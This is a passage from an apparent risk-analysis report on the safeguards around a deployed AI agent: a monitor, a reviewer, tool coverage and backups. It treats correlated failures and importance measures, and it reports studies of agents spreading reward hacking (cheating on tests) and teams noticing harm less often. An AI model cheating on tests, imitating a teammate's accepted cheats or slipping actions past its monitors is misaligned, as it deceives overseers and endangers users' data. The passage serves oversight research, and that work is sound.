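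Reporting both models' results is more informative for the company than averaging them. A simulation could combine the models by picking one at random in each run, weighted by how likely the company thinks each is to be right. If the company thought there was a 20% chance that the agent would keep trying, the average of the two point values would be about 0.0038. But neither model gives a figure near that, and the average doesn't show that the result depends on whether the agent would keep trying, which a sandbox test could settle. The NRC notes that nuclear analysts don't usually weight models in this way. They normally choose one and then check whether a credible alternative would change the decision.

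The choice of calculation method can matter as much as the choice of model. *Two-Dimensional Monte Carlo Simulation and Beyond* (Simon, 1999) applied four probabilistic methods to data on the risk of eating fish from one polluted American lake. The estimates of high-end risk ranged from about one in 5,000 to one in 300. The lowest estimate came from a method that allowed the pollution to change over time.

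Completeness uncertainty, or doubt about whether the model has left out ways for harm to occur, is even harder to handle. The NRC distinguishes causes that the analyst knows are missing from causes that nobody has thought of. For a known omission, the analyst can either extend the model or calculate an upper limit on its effect. Suppose the monitor is offline for one hour a week. If harmful attempts are equally likely at any time, the outage adds only about 0.00005 to the chance of loss per attempt, and the company can leave it out. The company can't leave the outage out for deliberate attacks, because an attacker might wait for that hour.

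No calculation can put a limit on the risk from causes that nobody has thought of. The company could add a leak term for them directly under the top event, but its distribution would be a guess. With a median of 0.001 and an error factor of 10, the term would have a mean of about 0.0027, which would double the mean result. The NRC relies instead on safety margins, several layers of defence, and monitoring after the decision. The company might similarly keep an extra offline backup even if it seems unnecessary from the simulation results.

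### Using intervals instead of distributions

If the panel knows only that L is between 0.1% and 10%, any distribution over that range adds an assumption about which values are more likely. Interval analysis avoids this by calculating only the lowest and highest possible results. In a tree made of AND and OR gates, the lowest result comes from setting every input to its lowest value, and the highest from setting every input to its highest.

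If the company treats the 5th and 95th percentiles of its four inputs as firm limits, the chance of permanent loss is between 0.0002 and 0.015 per attempt. The highest value is 80 times the lowest, whereas the top of the simulation's 90% range is about 12 times the bottom. The same calculation with the bowtie study's published ranges gives a probability of losing control between 4% and 30%.

Helton and colleagues show how easily a simulation can miss the ends of the interval of possible results. They knew only a range for each of eight uncertain quantities for a dike, and treated all values within a range as equally likely. In 10,000 random draws, the yearly chance of failure never exceeded about 0.018. When they tried all 256 combinations of the lowest and highest values, it reached 0.043. Independent random draws rarely put all eight quantities close to their worst values at once. If nothing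 justifies treating the quantities as independent, the rarity of such draws is weak evidence that the worst case is unlikely.

Analysts can also use intervals when they don't know how failures depend on each other. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) applies this approach to the fault tree of a pressure tank and notes that the original calculation, which assumed independence, had underestimated the chance of failure.

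The main drawback of intervals is that they leave out evidence about which values are more likely. The company's test results for the monitor make a miss rate of 10% much more likely than 15%, but an interval shows only that both are possible. With many inputs, the final interval can become so wide that almost any decision is consistent with it.

Intervals can also help people describe what they know. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that an AI model produces false information between 25% and 50%, which means at least as likely as two heads in two coin flips and at most as likely as one head in one flip. They recommend also rating the evidence as strong, moderate or weak. The company might rate its evidence for M as strong and its evidence for L as weak, so readers would know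 to trust the range for L less.

### Belief and plausibility

Dempster-Shafer theory also avoids assigning a single probability, but it can use partial evidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends it for AI catastrophes, where he thinks ignorance contributes much more uncertainty than chance does. The theory gives each statement a belief, which is the strength of the evidence for it, and a plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

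Lohn illustrates belief and plausibility with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have stars too. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, based on the three visible sides. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 shows how much is unknown, while the single figure of 1/3 does not.

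An expert can express a judgement about a catastrophe as three numbers that add up to one: confidence that it will happen, confidence that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn uses these to reconsider a study in which a group worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Both groups could have the same confidence that extinction will happen, 0.0005, if the sceptics had much stronger evidence against it and the worried group was almost entirely ignorant. This is only a mathematical possibility. Lohn points out that nobody asked the groups the questions needed to test it, and the reasons they gave suggest that their beliefs really did differ.

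The theory becomes less convincing when analysts combine several experts' opinions. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. The answer depends on what the analyst does with the remaining 85% and 80%, and on the rule for handling disagreement:

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 1 |
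| Confidence that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Confidence that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

In the first row, both experts have evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against it, so the combined belief is higher than either expert's, at 1 − (0.85 × 0.8) = 0.32. In the other two rows, both experts provide strong evidence against a catastrophe, so belief falls below 15%. Yager's rule counts the conflict between the experts, (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29, as ignorance, while Dempster's rule removes it and scales up the rest.

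Lohn admits that the variety of rules, and the strange results they sometimes give, are an important shortcoming. Experts also have less practice estimating belief and plausibility than probabilities. But the first choice in the table, between ignorance and evidence against, depends on what the experts meant, and they can't express that with a single probability. The company could ask its panel to rate separately the strength of the evidence that the sandbox results hold in real use and of the evidence that they don't.

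Analysts can also propagate belief and plausibility through a model. In a second version of the dike example, Helton and colleagues supposed that five equally credible experts had each given a range for three of the eight quantities. The plausibility that the yearly chance of failure exceeded 0.02 was 2.4%, and the belief was zero. Interval analysis could show only that such a value was possible, while a simulation with 10,000 draws produced no value that high.

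A simpler compromise is probably enough for a tree as small as the company's. The company can simulate the three inputs it knows fairly well and treat L as an interval, running the simulation once with L at 0.1% and once at 10%. The mean chance of permanent loss is 0.0013 in the first case and 0.0066 in the second. Readers can then see how much of the uncertainty comes from L without accepting a guess about which of its values are likely.

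## What changes when safeguards fail together?

If safeguards tend to fail on the same occasions, the chance that they all fail can be many times the product of their failure rates. In the company's example, a reviewer who relied too heavily on the monitor could triple the chance of permanent data loss, even if the overall miss rates stayed at 10% for the monitor and 20% for the reviewer. A single cause could also disable several safeguards at once, or the company could be wrong about several failure rates in the same direction. These problems need different calculations and remedies.

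### When one failure makes another likelier

The original calculation assumed that the monitor (M = 0.1) and the reviewer (H = 0.2) fail independently, so both missed 2% of harmful actions. Without that assumption, the formula is

P(both miss) = P(monitor misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the monitor missed)

Suppose the reviewer sees the monitor's verdict and barely looks at anything marked safe, and so misses 80% of what the monitor misses. Both then miss 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%, of harmful actions. A harmful action's chance of running rises to 0.089, and the chance of permanent loss per attempt rises from 0.0015 to 0.0045. With two attempts a year, the company should expect a loss about every 110 years instead of every 340.

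The reviewer's overall miss rate would not show the problem. A reviewer who misses 80% of the actions the monitor misses, but only 13% of those it catches, still misses 20% overall. The company has to test the reviewer specifically on actions the monitor misses. If the reviewer also misses many of those actions, hiding the monitor's verdict until the reviewer has decided may be an easy remedy.

### When one cause disables several safeguards

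A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards from one shared cause, such as a server crash or a disguise that fools every model trained on similar data. The usual way to model it is Fleming's beta factor, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508. The beta factor, β, is the share of a safeguard's failures that come from causes that disable the whole group. If two safeguards each fail with a small probability Q, the chance that both fail is about

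βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

Suppose the company adds a second monitor that also misses 10% of harmful actions, and a fifth of each monitor's misses come from a shared cause that makes both miss the same action. Then 0.02 + 0.08², or about 2.6%, of harmful actions get past both monitors. If the monitors' misses were independent, only 1% would.

Adding a third monitor of the same kind would lower the joint miss rate only to about 2.05%, and adding more would never bring it below 2%. The company would do better to find a monitor that works differently or move one of the existing monitors to another server.

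### When several failure rates are uncertain together

Suppose the company has bought two monitors of a new type and knows only that they share a miss rate, which is equally likely to be zero or 20%. If their misses are otherwise independent, both monitors miss 4% of harmful actions when the rate is 20% and none when it is zero. The probability that both miss a given harmful action is the average of these, 2%. Squaring the average miss rate of 10% would give only 1%.

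The general formula for an uncertain rate p that applies to both safeguards is

E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p)

Here E is the mean and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. In the example, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.1, so the expected joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Any distribution with that mean and standard deviation would give the same answer.

Here, one monitor's failure does not affect the other monitor. If the company learned the true failure rate, p, it could treat the failures as independent, so testing removes this kind of dependence. Until then, a Monte Carlo simulation should draw one value of p in each run and use it for both monitors. The bowtie study's interval was also narrow mainly because its simulation used separate draws for quantities that share a source of error.

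The correction matters most for the inputs with the least evidence. If two safeguards share an uncertain failure rate with a lognormal distribution, their expected joint failure rate is exp(σ²) times what it would be if their rates were independent. This adds only 6% for an error factor of 1.5, but multiplies the result by seven for an error factor of 10.

The same formula applies when some harmful actions are harder to detect than others. If both monitors catch every action in the easier half, and each independently misses 20% of the rest, 2% of all harmful actions again get past both monitors. Testing can measure this effect but not remove it, because the actions really differ in how hard they are to detect.

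Software engineers had a similar problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system compares the results. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how Eckhardt and Lee showed in theory that engineers could not assume the versions would fail independently. In 1986, the Knight-Leveson experiment found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers with similar training tend to misunderstand the same things. Hatton later showed that using several versions could still improve reliability, though by less than if the versions failed independently.

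### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

The Fréchet bounds give the lowest and highest possible chance of a combined failure when an analyst knows only the individual probabilities, a and b:

- Both fail: at least max(0, a + b − 1) and at most min(a, b).
- At least one fails: at least max(a, b) and at most min(1, a + b).

Between 0% and 10% of harmful actions therefore get past both the monitor and the reviewer. The upper limit is 10% because the monitor alone misses 10%. If the other failures are independent, the chance of permanent loss is between 0.0005 and 0.0055 per attempt. The reviewer who misses 80% of the actions the monitor misses is close to the worst case.

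Recovery might also be more likely to fail when the checks fail, because an action unusual enough to get past the monitor and the reviewer could also corrupt the backups. If the company assumes nothing about how the four failures are related, the chance of permanent loss could be anything from zero to 0.05. It would be 0.05 if recovery failed only when a harmful action had run.

The company can narrow the range if it has reason to believe the failures are positively associated, which roughly means that no failure makes another less likely. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) shows that the chance of all the failures happening is then at least the product of their probabilities. For the monitor and the reviewer, the joint miss rate would be between 2% and 10%.

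Positive association has the opposite effect at an OR gate, where any one failure is enough to cause harm. If two steps each fail in 10% of runs, at least one fails in 19% of runs when the failures are independent, but in only 10% when they always occur together. When failures are positively associated, assuming independence therefore overestimates the risk for a chain of steps that must all succeed, but underestimates it for a set of backups where harm occurs only if all of them fail.

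### How often language models fail together

Researchers have measured dependence between language models mostly in tasks other than monitoring. They often report a correlation, φ, between the models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same items. An analyst can convert it into a joint failure rate:

P(both fail) = ab + φ × √[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)]

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, n/[1 + (n − 1)φ], where n is the number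 of models and φ is the average correlation, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, reports an average correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models in different families. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between agents that shared a model. Switching one agent to a different model reduced the correlation in all six comparisons, but choosing a model from a different vendor did not consistently reduce it further. The vendor comparison used only one alternative model from the same vendor and one from another.

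For two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions, these correlations would have the following effect:

| Relationship between the monitors | φ | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1% |
| Different families, *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Average pair, Kohli | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Same family, *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Same model, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* | 0.92 | 9.3% |

A second copy of the same monitor would add almost no protection. Even for monitors from different families, the table corresponds to a beta factor of about 0.4, twice the 0.2 assumed earlier. These figures are only rough guides, because the models in Kohli's study were wrong about a third of the time, often on sentences that people also disagreed about. The correlation could be quite different for a monitor that rarely misses a destructive command.

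Diversity among safeguards helps, but it does not make their failures independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and shared errors remained across differences in model family, prompt style and training. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) took a majority vote among three or five programs written by language models. The vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% as much when one model had written them all.

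Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. They mainly measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard the average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. This measurement can't supply a beta factor for monitors, because a monitor can only block or allow an action, so two monitors that are both wrong always agree. The study is more useful for choosing monitors. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so two better monitors might have fewer misses but share a larger fraction of them.

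*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three reviewers voting on unsafe tasks, with the system failing if two of them are wrong. When all three relied on the same faulty observation, the failure rate rose from 0.4% to 99.6%. A shared error in a calculation raised it from 0.2% to 82%. These higher rates apply only when the shared fault is present, so the company would also need to know how often it occurs. If it affected only 1% of cases, the overall failure rate in the first example would still more than triple, from 0.4% to 1.4%.

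### When agents influence each other

Agents can also change each other's behaviour, which affects the failure rates themselves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models and typically about 30 runs for each combination of model and set-up. In one task, the agents had to build a program to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to find at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

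Programs built by teams missed more cases than those built by single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases found was 59 percentage points lower for teams. Teams tested the complete program less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to try to fix it. These three differences in behaviour statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap.

A company that replaced its human reviewer with an AI agent should therefore measure H with the monitor and the other agents present. An agent that misses 20% of harmful actions when working alone may miss more when it can assume another agent has checked, but the study doesn't show how much more. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gap for Mythos Preview was only 3 points, and the three behaviours explained the gaps less well. Adding reviewers did not reliably help in either task. Giving one agent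 responsibility for the safety of the whole system, together with a written safety specification, worked best.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines how one agent's misconduct affects others. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so they could pass it only by breaking an explicit rule. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

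In one experiment, catching cheats was not enough to stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record still cheated. Some of them might have cheated without seeing it.

This result bears on the company's assumption of two harmful attempts a year. Suppose the company runs several agents with a shared log, and each agent that reads about a blocked attempt has a 34% chance of trying something similar. If one other agent reads about each attempt, two initial attempts a year become about three. If three agents read about each attempt, each leads on average to slightly more than one further attempt, and the number of attempts grows until the company intervenes or no more agents are left to read the log.

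The 34% is only an illustration, because cheating on a test is much less serious than deleting customer data. Most of the experiments also used a single model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The company could measure the rate for its own agents by planting a record of a blocked attempt in the sandbox.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause as a parent node, with an arrow to each safeguard that the cause affects. Suppose 10% of harmful actions look like routine maintenance:

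| | Monitor misses | Reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like maintenance (10%) | 55% | 65% |
| Does not (90%) | 5% | 15% |
| Overall | 10% | 20% |

Within each of the first two rows, the monitor and the reviewer fail independently. They both miss (0.1 × 0.55 × 0.65) + (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.15), or 4.25% of harmful actions, and the chance of permanent loss is 0.0026 per attempt.

If the shared cause became more common and the share of disguised actions doubled to 20%, the network's estimates would rise to 15% for the monitor's miss rate, 25% for the reviewer's, and 0.0043 for the chance of permanent loss. An analyst using the original fault tree might update one miss rate and forget the other.

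*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to judge whether AI has raised the risk of cyberattacks above a tolerable threshold. The networks' nodes would cover AI capabilities, attackers and defences. One node might be the quality of an AI-generated attack, with "expert-level" as a possible state. Experts would supply the first probabilities, and each estimate would count as a number of imaginary observations based on the expert's confidence. Real data would then update the estimates.

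They illustrate the approach with phishing, but acknowledge that nobody has the data to validate such a network directly. Instead, they suggest partial checks, such as testing whether its structure matches known attack sequences and whether it would have predicted recent incidents. The proposal therefore gives stronger evidence that a network can organise expert knowledge than that its probabilities would be accurate.

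Networks also become harder to fill in as they grow. A safeguard with three possible causes of failure, each present or absent, needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also has no loops, so it can't directly represent an attacker who responds to the defences.

### Copulas

A copula links several probability distributions without changing any of them. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, recommends copulas for processes in which AI handles some of the steps. They rest on Sklar's theorem, which states that an analyst can write any joint distribution F as

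F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

Each Fᵢ is the distribution of one quantity, and the copula C describes all the dependence between the quantities. The company could keep its existing distributions for M, H, L and R and use a copula to make high values tend to occur together. This would make sense if the company worried that its sandbox was too easy, since its estimates of all four rates would then be too low.

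The analyst still has to choose a copula. The common Gaussian copula makes it rare for many quantities to take extreme values at once, while others, such as the t and Clayton copulas, make it more likely. Where there is no data on AI, Perrier suggests borrowing distributions from similar technologies and updating them later. The paper demonstrates the method on a simulated delivery business, so it doesn't test whether borrowed distributions are accurate.

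In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A Gaussian copula fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that this would happen on 2.1% to 2.3% of problems, and a Clayton copula predicted 2.6%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even 3.0% is higher than all the predictions.

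The copulas failed because correlations between pairs don't determine how often three or more models fail together. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and every pair jointly misses 2%. All three might miss the same 2%, or they might never all miss the same action. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases. This problem doesn't arise with only two safeguards, such as the monitor and the reviewer.

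Chen also warns against using the correlation between failures in a Gaussian copula. The copula gives each model a hidden score and counts a failure when the score crosses a threshold, so it needs the correlation between the hidden scores, which is higher (0.78 rather than 0.53 in this case). An analyst who used 0.53 would predict that all the models fail together on only 0.16% of problems.

### Is it worth adding parameters?

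Modelling dependence can require numbers that nobody knows. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues point out that five inputs have ten pairwise correlations and ten inputs have 45. They warn that the uncertainty in these new parameters may defeat the purpose of adding them. But most current models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues note is rarely justified. Leaving out the beta factor sets it to zero, as with the leak term, and the measurements from language models are evidence against a beta factor of zero.

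The company can first check whether the dependence matters. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, did this for a system in which three models read chemical safety records and a program took the majority answer. They varied the shared fraction of failures from zero to one, and the upper end of their estimate of the system's failure rate rose only from 6.1% to 7.1%. They defined shared failures as a fraction of the best model's failures, which were rare. Raising the voting program's failure rate from zero to 10% increased the upper end much more, to 15.5%. They could therefore reach a conclusion about the system without knowing the shared fraction.

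The same check gives a different result for the company's second monitor. If the two monitors are independent of each other and of the reviewer, adding the second reduces the chance of permanent loss from 0.0015 to 0.0006 per attempt. If the monitors share all their misses, adding the second makes no difference. The company should not pay for the second monitor until it knows more about how much their misses overlap.

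The Fréchet bounds need no extra parameters, and sometimes they are enough. If the company could accept one permanent loss every 50 years, it would not have to model how failures of the monitor and the reviewer are linked, because even the worst case is about one loss every 90 years. It would still have to show that recovery is independent of the checks, since without that assumption the worst case is one loss every ten years.

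More detailed data can narrow reliability bounds that are too wide. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, the guaranteed minimum reliability calculated from one data set rose from 0.25 to 0.41 when the calculation used more information about how failures occurred together.

For two safeguards, the company can often measure the dependence directly. It could plant 1,000 harmful actions, collect the roughly 100 that the monitor misses, mix them with harmless ones and give them to the reviewer. If the reviewer misses 40 of the 100, the company should use 40% for H in the fault tree, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 50%. The chance of permanent loss would then be about 0.0025 per attempt. This improves one number in the tree without adding parameters, but the planted actions have to include disguises that could get past both checks.

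The method gets harder to apply with each added safeguard. Only 40 actions would be left for testing recovery, and with a 5% failure rate the company would expect to see two failures. Planting more actions would help, but each one that gets through requires another restoration from backup. The company could instead keep one backup that neither the agent nor the systems running its safeguards can reach. That would rule out some of the shared causes of failure, leaving fewer to estimate.

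## Which inputs need the most evidence?

An input needs more evidence if the company is unsure of its value and learning that value could change a decision. In the company's example, the strongest candidates are L, the chance that a harmful action uses a tool connected to neither check, and R, the chance that recovery fails. The importance measures that nuclear engineers use most often give a different order because they rank failures by their effect on the risk, regardless of how uncertain their probabilities are.

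### Four importance measures

The four classic measures compare the present risk with the risk if one failure were certain or impossible. Let T be the chance of permanent loss per attempt, which is 0.00149 with the original point values. Let T₁ be the value of T if a given failure always happened, and T₀ its value if that failure never happened, with everything else unchanged.

- **Birnbaum importance** is T₁ − T₀. It is also the rate at which T rises with the failure's probability.
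- **Fussell-Vesely importance** is (T − T₀)/T, the share of the risk that would disappear if the failure never happened.
- **Risk achievement worth (RAW)** is T₁/T, the factor by which the risk would rise if the failure always happened.
- **Risk reduction worth (RRW)** is T/T₀, the factor by which the risk would fall if the failure never happened.

For example, if every harmful action used an unconnected tool, only recovery could save the data, and T would be 0.05. If no harmful action did, T would be 0.001. The Birnbaum importance of L is therefore 0.049, its Fussell-Vesely importance 0.33, its RAW 34 and its RRW 1.5. The same calculation for the other inputs gives this table:

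| Input | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | RAW | RRW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R: recovery fails | 0.030 | 1.00 | 20 | Infinite |
| M: the monitor misses the action | 0.0099 | 0.66 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| H: the reviewer misses it | 0.0050 | 0.66 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| L: the action uses an unconnected tool | 0.049 | 0.33 | 34 | 1.5 |

Fussell-Vesely importance is the most common of the four measures in fault tree analysis, according to *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (2024). L ranks last on this measure but first on RAW. R has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1 because data is permanently lost only if recovery fails. The column adds up to more than 1 because one loss usually involves several failures. M and H tie because they appear only in the same minimal cut set.

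Analysts can derive many other measures from Birnbaum's, as *A variance-based importance index for systems with dependent components* (2024) points out. If a failure has probability p and Birnbaum importance B, then

Fussell-Vesely = p × B/T

RAW = 1 + (1 − p) × B/T

L has the largest B in the table because a single event gets the action past both checks. Its Fussell-Vesely importance is small because p is only 1%, but its RAW is high because RAW is calculated with p set to 100%. *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014) compares the usual pair of RAW and Fussell-Vesely with a simpler pair, Birnbaum importance and the failure probability. It also gives the formula RRW = 1/(1 − Fussell-Vesely), so RRW and Fussell-Vesely always produce the same ranking.

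*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) recommends RRW for choosing what to improve and RAW for choosing what to maintain most carefully. On these figures, the company would gain most from better backups. It should also be very careful about giving the agent new tools, because L adds little risk at 1% but would add a great deal if it rose.

### Cut-offs in nuclear regulation

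American nuclear plants use these measures to decide which parts need special care. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, set out a procedure in 2005. A part counts as potentially significant to safety if it meets any one of three criteria:

- The Fussell-Vesely importances of all its failure modes add up to more than 0.005.
- The highest RAW of any of its own failure modes is above 2.
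- The highest RAW of any common-cause failure that includes it is above 20.

NEI gives the example of a valve with a total Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.011, which is above its cut-off, and a RAW of 1.7, which is below its cut-off. A common cause that would stop this valve and two others from opening has a RAW of 54, which is also above its cut-off. Meeting any one of the three criteria would have been enough.

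The NRC accepted this procedure for trial use in 2006. If a part has always counted as safety-related but turns out to have low significance, the plant can drop many of the special requirements for it, though it must still keep the part working. The cut-offs therefore help plants decide which parts can safely have fewer requirements.

Before classing a part that falls below every cut-off as of low significance, analysts recalculate its importance with all human-error probabilities at their 95th percentiles and then at their 5th, and do the same for common-cause failures. A panel of experts then reviews the result, but can't downgrade a part that the procedure has found significant. A company could adopt the same rule for its own list of inputs, so that nobody could remove an inconvenient one.

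The cut-offs have little theoretical basis. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (ACRS, 2000), the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted that different plants used different values and that nobody knew how these choices related to the risk of core damage. The committee preferred to calculate a decision's effect on the total risk directly wherever possible. The company can easily do this because it has only four inputs. NEI chose the nuclear cut-offs for plants with a great many parts, so all four of the company's inputs are far above them, and the company would learn nothing from applying them.

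ACRS also warned that a group of parts can be important even if none of its members is. In the company's tree, the monitor has a RAW of 7 and the reviewer 3.7. If both always failed, the chance of permanent loss would rise to 0.05, so together they have a RAW of 34. Anyone who looked only at the separate values would underestimate the danger of a cause that disables both.

Rankings can also leave gaps in the defences. In *Deciding with Thresholds*, Borgonovo and Cillo (2017) cite the risk analyst Robert Youngblood's warning that the parts with the highest importance may not be enough, even together, to prevent an accident. Suppose the company could not improve recovery and worked on M and H, the next two inputs by Fussell-Vesely importance. Even a perfect monitor and a perfect reviewer would not stop an action that went through an unconnected tool.

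Disagreement between measures has caused problems in practice. In one audit of a proposed set of criteria, NRC staff found that the criteria would have classed some areas of plants as having low significance, even though internal flooding there would have a greater than one in 1,000 chance of causing core damage. The company's L is similar because it is rare but removes two safeguards at once.

### Why importance differs from uncertainty

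The four measures use only the point values, so they can't show where the evidence is weak. If the company tested its monitor on a million realistic harmful actions and confirmed that M was 10%, none of the figures in the table would change. M would still have a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.66, although the company would have little more to learn about it. The figures would also be the same if the error factor for L were 1.5 instead of 10.

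The importance measures are also uncertain. If L were 10%, the top of its range, its Fussell-Vesely importance would be 0.83, while those of M and H would fall to 0.15. A cautious guess for one input can therefore hide the importance of others, which NEI calls masking. Where a pessimistic estimate of flooding dominates a plant's risk, NEI recommends calculating importance both with and without flooding.

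NEI cites an analysis which concluded that its importance measures, combined with repeating the calculations at the 5th and 95th percentiles, adequately handle uncertainty about failure rates. This may well be true for nuclear plants, where NEI reports that the distributions vary relatively little from plant to plant. But it is a weak reason to trust the same approach for the company, which doesn't know L to within a factor of ten.

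### Measuring each input's share of the uncertainty

The easiest way to include uncertainty is a one-at-a-time range. The analyst moves one input from the bottom of its range to the top, keeps the others at their point values, and records how far the result moves. With the 5th and 95th percentiles of the company's distributions, the ranges are:

| Input varied | Range of the input | Chance of permanent loss per attempt |
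|---|---|---|
| L | 0.1% to 10% | 0.0010 to 0.0059 |
| R | 2.5% to 10% | 0.0007 to 0.0030 |
| H | 10% to 40% | 0.0010 to 0.0025 |
| M | 6.7% to 15% | 0.0012 to 0.0020 |

L is now clearly first, and M has dropped to last because the company has tested the monitor most thoroughly. The method is quick and easy to explain, but it ignores how likely the ends of each range are. It also misses interactions between inputs. A high value of L raises the risk more when R is also high, but this table never combines them.

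A first-order Sobol index solves the first problem. It is the share of the result's variance that the company should expect to remove by learning one input exactly:

Sᵢ = Var(E[T | Xᵢ])/Var(T)

Here Xᵢ is the input, and E[T | Xᵢ] is the average result when that input has a known value and the others still vary. To calculate the index for L, the company fixes L at some value and averages T over M, H and R. The average is about 0.0012 + 0.053 × L. As L varies over its distribution, this average has a variance of 9.3 × 10⁻⁶. The variance of T is 13.0 × 10⁻⁶, so the index for L is about 72%. By the same method, R has an index of 10%, H 2% and M less than 1%. The remaining 15% of the variance comes from interactions, mostly between L and R.

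These indices depend heavily on the most extreme draws. If the simulation did not cap L at 100%, the variance of T would be more than a quarter higher, and the indices for L and R would be 75% and 8%. An analyst who cares more about ratios than absolute differences can use the variance of log T instead. L's share then falls to a little over half and R's rises to nearly 30%, but the order stays the same.

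Interactions also take more computing to estimate. *A new moment-independent uncertainty importance measure based on cumulative residual entropy* (2024) tested a fault-tree-style model with lognormal inputs. Estimates of the effects of single inputs settled after about 20,000 samples, and those of interactions after 40,000. The paper also compared several importance measures on that model, and all ranked the same input as the most influential. This agreement is reassuring about the choice of measure, but all the measures used the same assumed distributions.

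### What learning an input is worth

An input can have a large effect on the risk, or account for a large share of the variance, even when more evidence about it would not be useful. If the company would deploy the agent whatever it learned about L, it has no financial reason to study L before deploying. Borgonovo and Cillo distinguish value sensitivity (how far a result moves) from decision sensitivity (whether the best choice changes). RAW, RRW and Fussell-Vesely importance measure only value sensitivity.

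The expected value of perfect information measures the second. It is the average gain from learning something before a decision instead of after it. For a single input, the formula is

Value of learning Xᵢ = E[best expected payoff once Xᵢ is known] − best expected payoff now

Borgonovo and Cillo apply the idea to learning whether a part will fail, and they obtain a new measure from RAW and RRW, which standard software already calculates. The company can't find out in advance whether its next recovery will fail, but it can learn how often recovery fails. The calculation below therefore puts a value on learning the probabilities.

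Suppose the agent would save the company $1 million a year, a permanent loss of data would cost $200 million, and the agent attempts two harmful actions a year. With the mean chance of permanent loss, 0.00264 per attempt, the expected loss is

2 × 0.00264 × $200 million = $1.06 million a year

This is slightly more than the benefit. A company that cared only about expected money would not deploy the agent, and its payoff would be zero.

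Now suppose the company could learn L exactly. For a known value of L, averaging over the other inputs gives an expected yearly loss of about $0.49 million + $21.4 million × L. This equals the benefit of $1 million when L is about 2.4%. L has a 73% chance of being below this level, in which case the company would deploy and gain an average of about $340,000 a year. If L is higher, the company would still not deploy, and its payoff would be zero. The value of learning L is therefore 0.73 × $340,000, or about $250,000 for one year of use.

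The same method gives these values for the four inputs:

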